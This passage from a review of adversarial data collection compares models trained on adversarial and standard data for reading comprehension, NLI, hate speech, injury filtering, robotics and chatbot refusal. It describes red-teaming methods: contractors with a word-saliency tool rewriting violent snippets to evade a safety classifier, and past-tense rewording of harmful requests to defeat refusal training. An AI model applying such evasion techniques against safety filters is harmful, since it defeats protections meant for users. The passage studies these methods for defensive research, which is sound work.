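Wallace and colleagues compared the three groups' hypotheses to find out why the dynamic data trained a better model. The dynamic examples were harder, more complex, and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure than the standard ones. They also had fewer annotation artifacts. A classifier given only the hypothesis got 75.4% of the labels right on the standard data and 69.7% on the dynamic data.

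Both figures are high for data that was supposed to be clean. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI, though with a much simpler classifier. A likely reason for the high figures is that the dynamic data covers only ten paragraphs. A classifier trained on hundreds of labelled hypotheses about one paragraph can learn what the paragraph says without seeing it. If many hypotheses about the railway mention 1964 and are labelled "entailment", it can learn that 1964 is the right year. Unless the researchers held out whole paragraphs, some of the 75.4% and the 69.7% comes from knowledge of the paragraphs rather than from artifacts such as "not" signalling contradiction. The 5.7-point gap between the groups is more meaningful than either figure.

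These measurements fit the researchers' explanation that writers have to try new phenomena as the model improves, which makes the data more diverse, and that training on diverse data produces a model that does well on a wide range of inputs. They don't prove it, because the dynamic hypotheses were harder, more varied and more complex, had fewer artifacts, and workers spent more time on them. Any of these differences, or a difference between the workers, could have caused the gain. Three groups also give only three data points for relating diversity to accuracy.

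The reduction in artifacts may also not be what caused the improvement. The editing protocols of Bowman and colleagues reduced artifacts more sharply, yet the resulting data trained worse models. Diversity is a better candidate explanation, since sentences made by editing a premise are probably not very varied. But neither study changed the diversity of a training set while holding everything else fixed.

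A researcher could run such an experiment with the released data by training one model on a varied subset of the standard hypotheses and another on a repetitive subset of the dynamic ones, with the subsets matched on size and difficulty. If the varied standard subset did as well as dynamic data, the model in the loop would matter only as a way of getting variety, and there might be a cheaper way to get it.

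*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports four rounds of dynamic adversarial collection for German hate-speech detection, each with a different way of finding examples. With the amount of data held equal, the rounds in which people wrote the examples by hand helped the classifier more than the others, but a mixture of several rounds gave more consistent improvements. This fits the idea that variety across rounds is useful, although the study compares adversarial rounds only with each other, not with standard data.

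### Whether more than twenty rounds would help

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) knew of no study with more than 20 rounds. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, they analyzed the question mathematically, and their main result is that progress can stall after three rounds.

In each round of their model, researchers train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current training data. Annotators then find cases in the wider population that it gets wrong, and the researchers add these to the training data, giving each round equal weight. The final prediction comes from a vote of all the classifiers. The model assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that annotators return a representative sample of the errors.

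To see why early rounds help, suppose the original data already resembles the wider world and the first classifier is wrong on a share ε of cases. Those errors make up half of the next training mix. The second classifier is wrong on at most ε of the whole mix, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of the first one's errors, and both are wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, a third classifier shares errors with the first on at most 3ε² of cases and with the second on at most 6ε². A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε², or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

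Further rounds bring no such guarantee. Each new batch of errors makes the older ones a smaller share of the data, so a new classifier can fail on cases that earlier ones had learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data or the votes, there are situations in which the error is at least ε²/8.

This is consistent with the result of Wallace and colleagues, in which dynamic data took the lead only after round 4. The lower bound describes a worst case and is far below the errors in the NLI study. If ε were about 16%, the floor of ε²/8 would be 0.3%, while the dynamic model was still wrong on 15.6% of the expert test. The upper bound of 11ε² would be 28%, which is too loose to be informative. Wallace and colleagues also trained one model on the accumulated data instead of taking a vote. The floor is unlikely to be what would have stopped their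 progress in round 30 or 40.

Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and 50 times on SNLI. In both cases the error levelled off above zero, although a classifier with no errors existed by construction. But the simulations only gave more weight to existing examples that the current model got wrong. They didn't include new examples, which are the main thing human writers are supposed to contribute.

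Their result on wrong labels is more worrying in practice. Suppose 2% of all possible examples have random labels in a task with two classes. Any classifier gets about half of those wrong, which is 1% of all examples. If it also gets 1% of the correctly labelled examples wrong, about half of the errors that annotators find are noise. If that 1% falls to 0.25%, noise makes up about 80% of the errors. As the model improves, a growing share of the new data therefore consists of examples that no model can learn. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this for when the share of random labels exceeds ε.

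The NLI study had a 15.6% error rate, so it was probably far from that point, and its label checks would have removed many of the bad examples. These checks become more important and more expensive as rounds accumulate, because people will disagree on a larger share of the examples that beat a strong model.

Shirali and colleagues show that a more elaborate design can do better. It runs the three-round process three times, trains each run partly on the errors of the previous runs' combined models, and combines the three results by vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of model building in sequence, and they say the gain comes with a significant increase in complexity.

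## Does the pattern hold for other tasks and newer models?

Adversarial data has mostly had the same effect outside question answering and NLI, helping a lot on adversarial tests and little on ordinary ones. The evidence comes from studies published between 2019 and 2026 on offensive messages, film reviews, violent stories, robot arms and chatbots. None reports randomly assigning writers to an adversarial and a standard group, and several have no standard group at all. The robot study also found large gains on ordinary tests, but its standard demonstrations were unusually uniform.

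### Offensive messages

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) is the oldest of these studies and the most like the question-answering experiments. It collected offensive messages in two ways. Standard writers sent messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger they had just met online. Adversarial writers got the same instructions, except that their messages also had to get past a BERT classifier fine-tuned on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

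Each group wrote 3,000 messages in three rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new adversarial messages, and writers then had to fool both the original version and the latest one. On average they succeeded 4.56 times out of 5 in the first round and 1.6 times in the third.

The adversarial writers mostly avoided swearing, because the classifier caught it. About 18% of the standard messages contain a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones. Adversarial writers relied more on negation, figures of speech and background knowledge, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

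Every training set included the Wikipedia comments, plus nine harmless chit-chat messages for each new offensive one. The table gives F1 for the offensive class. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the model flags).

| Offensive messages added to the Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | Standard messages | Adversarial messages |
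| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| 800 standard | 80.6 | 83.3 | 27.4 |
| 1,600 standard | 81.1 | 85.8 | 41.7 |
| 2,400 standard | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| 800 adversarial | 81.3 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| 1,600 adversarial | 78.9 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| 2,400 adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The first model scores zero on the adversarial messages because the set includes only messages it misclassified. After three rounds, the adversarially trained model scores 26 points higher than the standard one on those messages. It scores 4.3 points lower on the standard messages, a test that favours the standard model, and 4.1 points lower on the Wikipedia comments, which both models trained on.

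The loss on Wikipedia comes from false alarms. For every 100 offensive comments in the test, the model trained on 2,400 standard messages finds 82 and wrongly flags 18 harmless comments. The one trained on 2,400 adversarial messages finds 86 and wrongly flags 35 (calculated from the reported precision and recall). Dinan and colleagues adjusted how readily each model flags a message, using validation messages of the kind it had trained on. A model has to flag more readily to catch subtle insults, so some of the extra false alarms may come from this adjustment. Repeating the adjustment on Wikipedia comments might recover part of the loss.

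The score on the standard messages peaked after the second round of adversarial data. The researchers suspect that the final model had become too specialized. But three rounds may be too few, since standard data was also ahead for the first four rounds of the 20-round NLI study.

The comparison holds the number of messages and most of the instructions fixed, but the researchers don't describe how they assigned workers to the two groups or report how much these scores vary across training seeds. They also gave adversarial writers a suggested topic half of the time, and don't mention topics for the standard group. The standard test contains only 300 offensive messages, so the 4.3-point difference there could be due to chance. The 26-point difference on adversarial messages is too large for any of these factors to explain.

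### Four sources of German hate speech

The researchers who built GAHD, the German hate-speech dataset from *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, had no standard group. Instead they compared different kinds of adversarial data at equal size. Their annotators were students or university staff, and each of the four rounds had its own source of examples:

- In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier.
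- In the second, they mostly checked machine translations of English adversarial examples that had fooled it.
- In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that it had flagged as hate speech, nearly always wrongly.
- In the fourth, they mostly edited earlier examples so that the correct label flipped.

The classifier was a German model with about 335 million parameters, already trained on web posts and comments. The researchers added 800 training examples, either from one round or mixed from all four, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck, a synthetic test suite that checks one skill at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

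| Source of the 800 examples | Hate speech in that source | All of HateCheck (76.8% before) | Neutral statements about protected groups (35.7% before) | Implicit insults (74.5% before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free writing | 46% | +2.8 | +46.4 | −3.4 |
| Translations | 74% | +1.2 | −31.4 | +23.4 |
| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 | +45.0 | −31.0 |
| Edited examples | 39% | +1.3 | +57.9 | −30.3 |
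| All four mixed | 42% | +9.8 | +55.0 | +3.4 |

The classifier initially labeled almost two thirds of neutral statements about protected groups as hate speech. Training on examples from a single round often reduced one kind of error but increased another. The newspaper sentences are almost all harmless, so training on them made the model flag less text and miss implicit insults. The translations are mostly hate speech and had the opposite effect, as *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* also suggests.

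The balance of labels can't explain the whole result, though. The edited examples have nearly the same share of hate speech as the mixture, but they raised overall accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the mixture, so variety seems to have helped too.

Adding the translations slightly lowered performance on ordinary test data from the same web sources as the original training data. It's unknown whether 800 ordinary examples written by the same annotators would have helped as much on HateCheck. More web posts probably would not have, since the classifier had already been trained on thousands of them.

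### How large the adversarial share should be

The most direct evidence on how the amount of adversarial data affects generalization comes from *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, which defines "adversarial" differently. Its "human adversarial" samples closely resemble other training examples but have different labels, and no one wrote them to fool a model. For example, the positive review "The lasagne was awesome" becomes negative if "awesome" changes to "under cooked".

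The researchers varied the number of adversarial samples while keeping the training set's size and label balance fixed. For the film-review task, people had made these samples by editing reviews by hand. The researchers trained models on 500 or 2,000 reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews, tweets and a "contrast set" of minimally edited film reviews, which are much like the adversarial training samples. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on 2,000 reviews, averaged over five runs.

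| Adversarial rate | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets | Contrast set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 88.2 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 90.1 | 77.8 | 89.2 |
| 20% | 88.4 | 89.9 | 70.3 | 89.2 |
| 30% | 88.7 | 90.0 | 73.7 | 89.3 |
| 90% | 86.9 | 87.0 | 70.4 | 92.9 |

The highest share of adversarial samples works best on the contrast set. On Amazon and Yelp, accuracy is flat up to a 30% share and one to three points lower at 90%. The 4.8-point gain on tweets at 10% could easily be chance, because the standard errors are 3.6 points without adversarial samples and 1.4 with them.

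The researchers recommend a rate of 10% to 30%, where the rate is the number of negative examples that have a near-twin among the positive ones, divided by the number of positive examples. In a balanced set of 2,000 reviews, that is 100 to 300 adversarial reviews, or 5% to 15% of the whole set.

Most of the support for this recommendation comes from two other tasks, in which a program generated the pairs. In the first, detecting whether a medical abstract contains a certain combination of keywords, a 10% rate raised F1 from 47.6 to 62.9. In the second, finding one type of relationship between chemicals and proteins, a 30% rate raised F1 from 39.4 to 55.3. On the keyword task, adding some adversarial samples beat adding only random ones by up to 20 points, but the advantage faded as the training set passed about 6,000 examples. The recommendation therefore applies mainly to small datasets.

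RoBERTa is a clear exception. With 2,000 reviews, its accuracy on tweets was 76.6% with no adversarial samples and between 63% and 69% at every other rate of adversarial samples. The researchers attribute such cases to the randomness of training, but that seems unlikely to explain the drop to 63.2% at the 20% rate, which is more than three standard errors.

None of these studies varied the share of examples written to fool a model while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence on how that share affects results is indirect. In *Beat the AI*, such examples did not hurt RoBERTa when they made up a tenth of its training data. In the randomized study, they lowered its scores when they made up a third, but the two studies also used different kinds of test.

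### A filter for violent stories

In a safety application, a single bad failure may matter more than average accuracy. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial data with this in mind at the AI-safety organization Redwood Research, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a 304-million-parameter relative of BERT.

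The team first trained it on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored below 5%, with no help. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets using a tool that highlights the words that matter most to the classifier and suggests replacements that lower its score. This added 4,904.

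After each attack, the team retrained the classifier, replacing ordinary snippets with an equal number of adversarial ones. The first classifier therefore serves as a control trained on the same amount of standard data. In the last training set, 11% of the snippets are adversarial, and GPT-3 wrote two thirds of those.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. With the rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. For the main measurement with the tool, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was, a control that few studies of this kind have. One researcher blindly rated ten failures per classifier and found that the remaining failures were also somewhat less blatant.

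Adversarial training made little difference on ordinary continuations. The team collected 100,033 new ones, of which 2,447 were injurious. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of these. The first blocked 25.5% of the harmless continuations, and the last blocked 24.5%.

This is weak evidence that adversarial data doesn't help on ordinary cases, because a perfect classifier would have caught only two more examples. The team had set the classifiers to block anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. The result does show that replacing 11% of the ordinary data caused no visible harm.

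Four months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had taken about 40 minutes to find a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The classifier also seemed to have learned little from the adversarial examples. At a cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites non-injurious, although most were injurious.

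dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites. If so, it became wary of one style of example without getting better at spotting injuries in general. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the model only once while they were using the rewriting tool. The remedy he proposed, retraining on many small batches of fresh examples, is close to what Wallace and colleagues did for NLI.

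The incentives also produced borderline examples. The team asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, so contractors hinted at injuries instead of describing them. These examples therefore gave the classifier little training on the blatant cases that the project most wanted to prevent.

### Disturbing a robot's demonstrations

Robots often learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm remotely while a computer records the camera images and movements. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) added a second person to disrupt the demonstrations. The second person moved a piece of fruit as the first reached for it with the arm, moved the plate, or changed the instruction after the robot had picked up the fruit.

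Unlike adversarial collection in the language studies, this method has no model in the loop. The second person makes the task harder for the human demonstrator regardless of the robot's current weaknesses, so the result is closer to deliberately varied data than to data written against a model.

The researchers recorded 120 ordinary demonstrations (90,000 video frames) and 80 disturbed ones (96,000 frames). They fine-tuned copies of π0, an openly available model that turns images and instructions into movements, on one set or the other. They also trained copies on only about half or about a fifth of the disturbed demonstrations. The table gives success rates over ten attempts per task.

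| Training data | Undisturbed: pick up | Undisturbed: place | Disturbed: pick up | Disturbed: place | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ordinary demonstrations | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% of the disturbed ones | 50% | 75% | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| 50% of the disturbed ones | 83% | 75% | 63% | 75% | 74% |
| All disturbed ones | 90% | 88% | 83% | 94% | 89% |

In the 20% result, training on about 16 disturbed demonstrations worked better than training on 120 ordinary ones. Most of the gap comes from the disturbed tests, which resemble the disturbed training conditions. When nobody interfered, the two models picked up fruit equally well.

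The ordinary model was weak because its demonstrations all used one table height, with the object near the centre of the table. At the standard height, it picked up the fruit every time from the centre and never from elsewhere, which explains its 50% success rate. The disturbed demonstrations covered the whole table and several heights. The comparison lacks a control set of ordinary demonstrations that start from varied positions and heights, with nobody interfering, so the gain could come from moving the fruit between demonstrations rather than during them.

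Huang and colleagues argue that moving objects between demonstrations takes a lot of work, and that disturbing a single demonstration adds variety with less. Their figures partly support this. Recording and labelling took about 46 milliseconds per frame with either method. The disturbed method needs a second person, which could double the labour, but collecting a fifth as much data this way would still take at most about 30 minutes of people's time, compared with 70 minutes for the full ordinary set.

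The method worked less well on a much smaller model, and the researchers describe this result without giving measurements. The model became more robust, but it wavered while grasping when the object's height changed. They think the causes were the difficulty of judging depth and the limited capacity of small models.

### Language models since 2024

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran the only study here that trains recent chatbots, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, two openly available chat models from 2024, to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has reworded them. Both are small and old compared with the strongest systems of 2026.

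They argue that earlier training of this kind uses too narrow a set of attacks, so a model that resists elaborate ones can still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense. To get more varied prompts, they took harmful answers from an existing dataset and had another language model write prompts that could have produced them. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the best 16 for each, and trained on these with small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt.

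One of their experiments bears on selection. They trained one copy of Llama on the 16 prompts per behaviour that were most likely to draw the harmful answer from the undefended model, and another copy on the 16 least likely. With both copies tuned to comply with harmless requests equally often, the first resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. Even one of the likeliest prompts per behaviour gave 46%. The two sets were the same size, so the number of prompts can't explain the gap. (In the main results, the same recipe resisted 68% of these attacks, so the scores vary by about ten points between evaluations.)

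This looks like the reverse of the question-answering result, where keeping only the successful attacks hurt performance, mainly on ordinary questions. But the tests differ because the attacks on Llama came from the same method that wrote the training prompts, which favours training on prompts that work.

The chatbot study's closest equivalent to an ordinary test is XSTest, a set of requests that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. After the full training, Llama's score for complying with these harmless requests fell from 66% to 46%, and Qwen's fell from 75% to 46%. The new prompts may not have caused Llama's drop, because an earlier training method without them also left its score at 46%. Refusing a harmless request is similar to a false alarm, the error that the offensive-language classifier made twice as often. On a broad knowledge test, Llama's score was unchanged and Qwen's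 fell by 1.6 points.

A machine wrote all of these training prompts, so the experiment has no hurried writers, bonuses or disputed labels. It shows that choosing a better attack can double a model's resistance to that kind of attack, but it's poor evidence about data that crowdworkers write.

None of these studies compares a recent language model fine-tuned on human-written adversarial data with the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of human-written standard data. The film-review study leaves larger models to future work. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make far fewer mistakes on their task but to leave researchers in much the same position, because even the best models of 2022 misunderstood things that people understand. These experiments don't test that prediction, which is now four years old.

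## Do gains on adversarial test sets count as better generalization?

Adversarial training data raised scores on adversarial test sets in nearly every study, often by ten points or more, while scores on ordinary test sets mostly stayed flat or fell. These gains count as generalization in a narrow sense, because they carry over to questions that other people wrote to fool other models. But adversarial test sets leave out much of the task, and a model can improve on them while getting worse at the rest.

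### A test that one model has to fail

For the part of *Beat the AI* written against BERT, Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that BERT got wrong. BERT therefore scores 0.0 EM on that part by construction, although the same model scored 82.7 EM on SQuAD's validation questions. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that anyone could give any imperfect model a score of zero by building a test entirely from its errors.

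A model's low score on an adversarial test set is partly specific to the trained copy that the questions were written to fool. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT with new random seeds, the new copies averaged 19.7 exact match (EM) on the validation questions where the original had scored 0.

To see how a new seed can do this, suppose writers submit 100 questions. Every copy of BERT gets the same 30 right and another 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. The copy in the loop fails 50 questions, the 30 that every copy fails and 20 of the other 40, and these become the test set. A new copy gets about half of those 20 right, so it scores about 20%. Neither copy is better, because both would get about 50 of the original 100 right.

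Any gain from adversarial training therefore has to be compared with the gain from retraining. The table gives EM on the test questions that fooled each model, averaged over ten seeds for the retrained models.

| Model | Copy in the loop | Retrained on SQuAD with a new seed | Trained on 10,000 questions that fooled the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 37.4 |
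| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 30.2 |

Training on adversarial data improves BERT by 37.4 points over the copy used in the annotation loop, but changing the seed alone improves it by 18.9, about half as much. A new seed also gives about half of RoBERTa's gain. BiDAF does better with a new seed than with adversarial data.

The last two columns differ in more than the kind of data, because the retrained models had the full SQuAD training set. When Bartolo and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial questions to all of SQuAD, BERT's EM on the questions that had fooled it rose from 24.4 to 43.7, and RoBERTa's EM on the questions that had fooled it rose from 16.1 to 34.7. These gains of about 19 points are far too large to come from chance differences between seeds. Most of the gains in other studies are also differences between two newly trained models, so they don't include the points a model gains just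 from being retrained.

### Weaknesses that many copies share

A new copy of BERT still got about four in five of these questions wrong, so most of the weaknesses the writers found weren't specific to one copy. Nie and colleagues tried to rule out weaknesses specific to one copy while collecting *Adversarial NLI*. In rounds 2 and 3, they trained several RoBERTa models with different seeds and picked one at random each time a writer submitted a hypothesis, so a trick that worked on only one copy would usually fail. RoBERTa still scored 19.3% on the second round's test set and 20.4% on the third's, below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses of this class of model, which seems right.

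Other pretrained models share some of BERT's weaknesses. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same 23,100 search queries as the BERT model that their question writers tried to fool. RoBERTa scored 7.3 EM on the questions that had fooled BERT and 28.6 on a random selection of the same writers' questions.

But a model still does worse on a test set written to fool the same type of model. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same data, which included all three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. The table gives each model's accuracy.

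| Model | MultiNLI, same genres | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the test set written to fool BERT, but by less than one point on the two written to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which none of the three sets were written to fool, scores highest on the two RoBERTa sets, although it scores below RoBERTa on MultiNLI. Each test set has 1,000 to 1,200 examples, so a difference of one or two points between models could be chance, but the drop in RoBERTa's lead from 16 points to less than one is too large to be chance.

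The same thing happened in question answering. After training on SQuAD and all three *Beat the AI* sets, BERT scored 1.5 F1 points higher than RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and RoBERTa scored 2.9 points higher than BERT on those that had fooled BERT.

### Why DROP sides with the adversarial sets

In the randomized study, adversarial data gave clearly better results on only one of the twelve datasets, DROP, but DROP was also collected adversarially. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) let workers submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong.

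Dua and colleagues also steered the writers towards numbers. They chose Wikipedia passages with many numbers, especially summaries of American football games and articles about history, and showed the writers sample questions that involved adding, counting, finding the largest value or comparing. Two thirds of the answers in the training set are numbers. One of the simpler questions asks whether a king went first to Castile or Aragon. In the passage, he sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona, in Aragon, in 1518, but BiDAF answered "Aragon".

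Adversarial training data could help on DROP because the writers of both were trying to beat a model, or because both wrote about quantities. Bartolo and colleagues labelled a sample of 100 questions from each dataset. Comparisons made up 60% of the DROP sample, compared with 11% of the sample that fooled BiDAF, 1% of the one that fooled BERT and 3% of the one that fooled RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues use this to explain why the questions that fooled BiDAF were the best training data for DROP.

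Comparison questions in the training data explain only a small part of the gain on DROP. RoBERTa scored 13 F1 points higher on DROP after training on the questions that fooled BERT, which contain almost no comparisons, than after training on SQuAD. Training on the questions that fooled BiDAF raised the score by only about 3 points more. Restricting the test to single-span answers also removed most of DROP's arithmetic.

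A more likely reason for most of the gain is that DROP and the adversarial sets, unlike SQuAD, contain few questions that a model can answer by matching words. In the randomized study, questions about numbers may have mattered more, because the adversarial writers asked them more often. Either way, the gain on DROP is another gain on adversarial questions and is little evidence about performance on ordinary ones.

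### The case that the gains matter

People can answer most of these questions, so models don't fail only because the questions are impossible. On the *Beat the AI* test questions that fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, people scored 78.5, 76.9 and 73.7 F1, while RoBERTa trained on all of SQuAD scored 64.3, 43.5 and 26.7. The gap on DROP was even wider in 2019, when experts scored 96.4 F1 and the best existing system scored 32.7.

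The human scores on *Beat the AI* are somewhat inflated because they come from the same checkers whose answers decided which questions stayed in the test. Questions that the model failed were kept only if people could answer them. About 17% of the questions written against RoBERTa didn't pass this check. If people had scored zero on all of them, their EM would fall from 58.7 to about 48. That is still about three times the 16.1 that a retrained RoBERTa scored, so the selection doesn't explain most of the gap.

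The weaknesses also seem general enough to be worth fixing. When tested on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, both BERT and RoBERTa improved about as much from training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model, as from training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

In some applications, people try to defeat the model. Someone who wants to get an insult past a moderation filter will reword it until it passes, as the adversarial writers did in the study of offensive messages. In these applications, an adversarial test set is fairly close to actual use.

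### The case against adversarial benchmarks

Samuel Bowman, who led the 2020 study of NLI writing protocols, argued in a keynote that it is "essentially impossible" to build a usable fixed benchmark through adversarial collection (abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2022). He objects that a fixed adversarial test set misrepresents the task and can reorder models arbitrarily, penalizing those that resemble the current best systems. He accepts that adversarial collection can be useful for training data, for finding out when models fail, and for live contests between models.

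An adversarial test set misrepresents the task because the model in the loop already has many of the skills that the task requires. Bowman and Dahl point out that questions testing those skills never enter the set, since the model answers them correctly. A new model that lacks these skills therefore loses no points. In *Beat the AI*, training on the questions that fooled RoBERTa raised RoBERTa's score on such questions but lowered it on SQuAD, a loss that the adversarial score alone would not show.

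The questions that remain may also be odd. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) share this worry in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, although they find adversarial evaluation appealing.

A test set built from one model's errors can change how models rank. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 ordinary questions wrong, and those 20 become the test set. Model B also gets 20 of the 100 wrong, but they are spread evenly, so only 4 of them are in A's 20. Model C gets only 10 wrong, but all 10 are among A's 20. On the new test, A scores 0%, C scores 50% and B scores 80%. B beats C despite making twice as many errors on the original 100 questions, because fewer of its errors overlap with A's.

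### How much reordering happens in practice

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Bowman and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 18 pretrained models. Most of its experiments filter existing test sets, because paying people to write a new set against each model would cost too much. The filtering program fine-tunes the adversary model on part of the training data and takes the model's internal representation of each example. It then trains many simple classifiers on these representations, removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

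Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Their ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Every model except the weakest, which were already at the bottom, fell in the ranking when its own pretrained version was the adversary, usually by several places.

Filtering with stronger adversaries also left examples whose labels the original annotators had agreed on less. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

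The results support Bowman's claim more for filtered sets than for human-written ones. When all 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change the order, so part of the instability is noise, as Phang and colleagues say. When they tested the models on *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*, the model in the loop did disproportionately badly, but stronger models generally still did better than weaker ones. This evidence is limited too, because only two of the 18 had been the model in the loop for those sets, and neither was among the strongest. "Arbitrarily" seems too strong for the human-written sets, although comparing the model in the loop with other models on such a set is clearly unfair.

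### Whether the objection applies to training data

Bowman's argument is about ranking models, whereas the studies of training data compare two copies of the same model. Either both copies share the architecture and pretraining of the model the writers were trying to fool, or neither does, so this kind of unfairness mostly cancels out.

But the models in the loop for *Beat the AI* had trained on SQuAD, so a model trained on similar standard questions probably shares more of their errors than one trained on something else. It would be like model C, and a model trained on unusual data would be like model B. A model trained on adversarial data could then score higher by making different errors rather than fewer.

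In the randomized study, RoBERTa's average on the *Beat the AI* test sets was almost the same after training on standard crowdworker questions as after training on an equal number of search queries, which are much less like SQuAD. Being unlike SQuAD wasn't enough to raise the score, but random adversarial questions did raise it. RoBERTa probably learned something from them that it doesn't learn from standard questions, such as how to answer when the passage and the question use different words.

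Whether the gain on adversarial questions is worth having depends on how often such questions come up. The same random adversarial set lowered RoBERTa's average score on the twelve MRQA test sets by 1.3 points. Because it raised the score on adversarial questions by 9.2 points, it gives a higher overall score if more than about one in eight of the questions the model faces resemble the adversarial ones (1.3 / (1.3 + 9.2)). Leaving out DROP doubles the loss to 2.6 points and raises the threshold to more than one in five. None of the studies estimates how common such questions are, and defenders of adversarial test sets need that number to show that the gains matter in ordinary use.

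### Test sets that would separate the two readings

If training on adversarial data makes a model better at the task, its scores should also rise on questions that weren't written to fool a model. If it only teaches the model to handle adversarial questions, its scores should rise only on adversarial test sets.

Naturally occurring questions are the most direct test, because the people who asked them wanted an answer. Results on Natural Questions, the main example, are mixed. Bowman and Dahl note that people tailor their questions to what they think the product can do. Someone typing into a search engine is unlikely to ask a question that takes three steps of reasoning. Bartolo and colleagues found that 42% of a sample of Natural Questions had answers that the passage states almost word for word. A model could therefore improve a lot at harder reading comprehension without gaining much on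 Natural Questions. NLI has no natural source of test data, since people don't ordinarily write pairs of premises and hypotheses.

Expert-written sets can include harder cases without a model choosing them. The best example is the expert test from Wallace and colleagues, on which models trained on dynamic adversarial data scored highest. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers who write tests focus on phenomena their field already studies. That concern applies here, because the five outside experts had all published on NLI and spurious correlations and so knew where models tend to fail. Wallace and colleagues found the same trend on a validation set that pooled held-out examples from their three groups, but two of those groups had written their examples against a model.

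Test sets written to fool unrelated models would show whether a gain depends on which model the question writers faced. That model should differ in pretraining and fine-tuning data from both the model under test and the one used to collect the training data. The closest result so far comes from the randomized study, where training on random questions written against BERT prepared RoBERTa better for questions that had fooled BiDAF than training on standard questions did. The model used to write the test also has to be strong. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the questions that had fooled BiDAF, only 4.4 points below people, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

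## Why are the gains on ordinary test sets small or negative?

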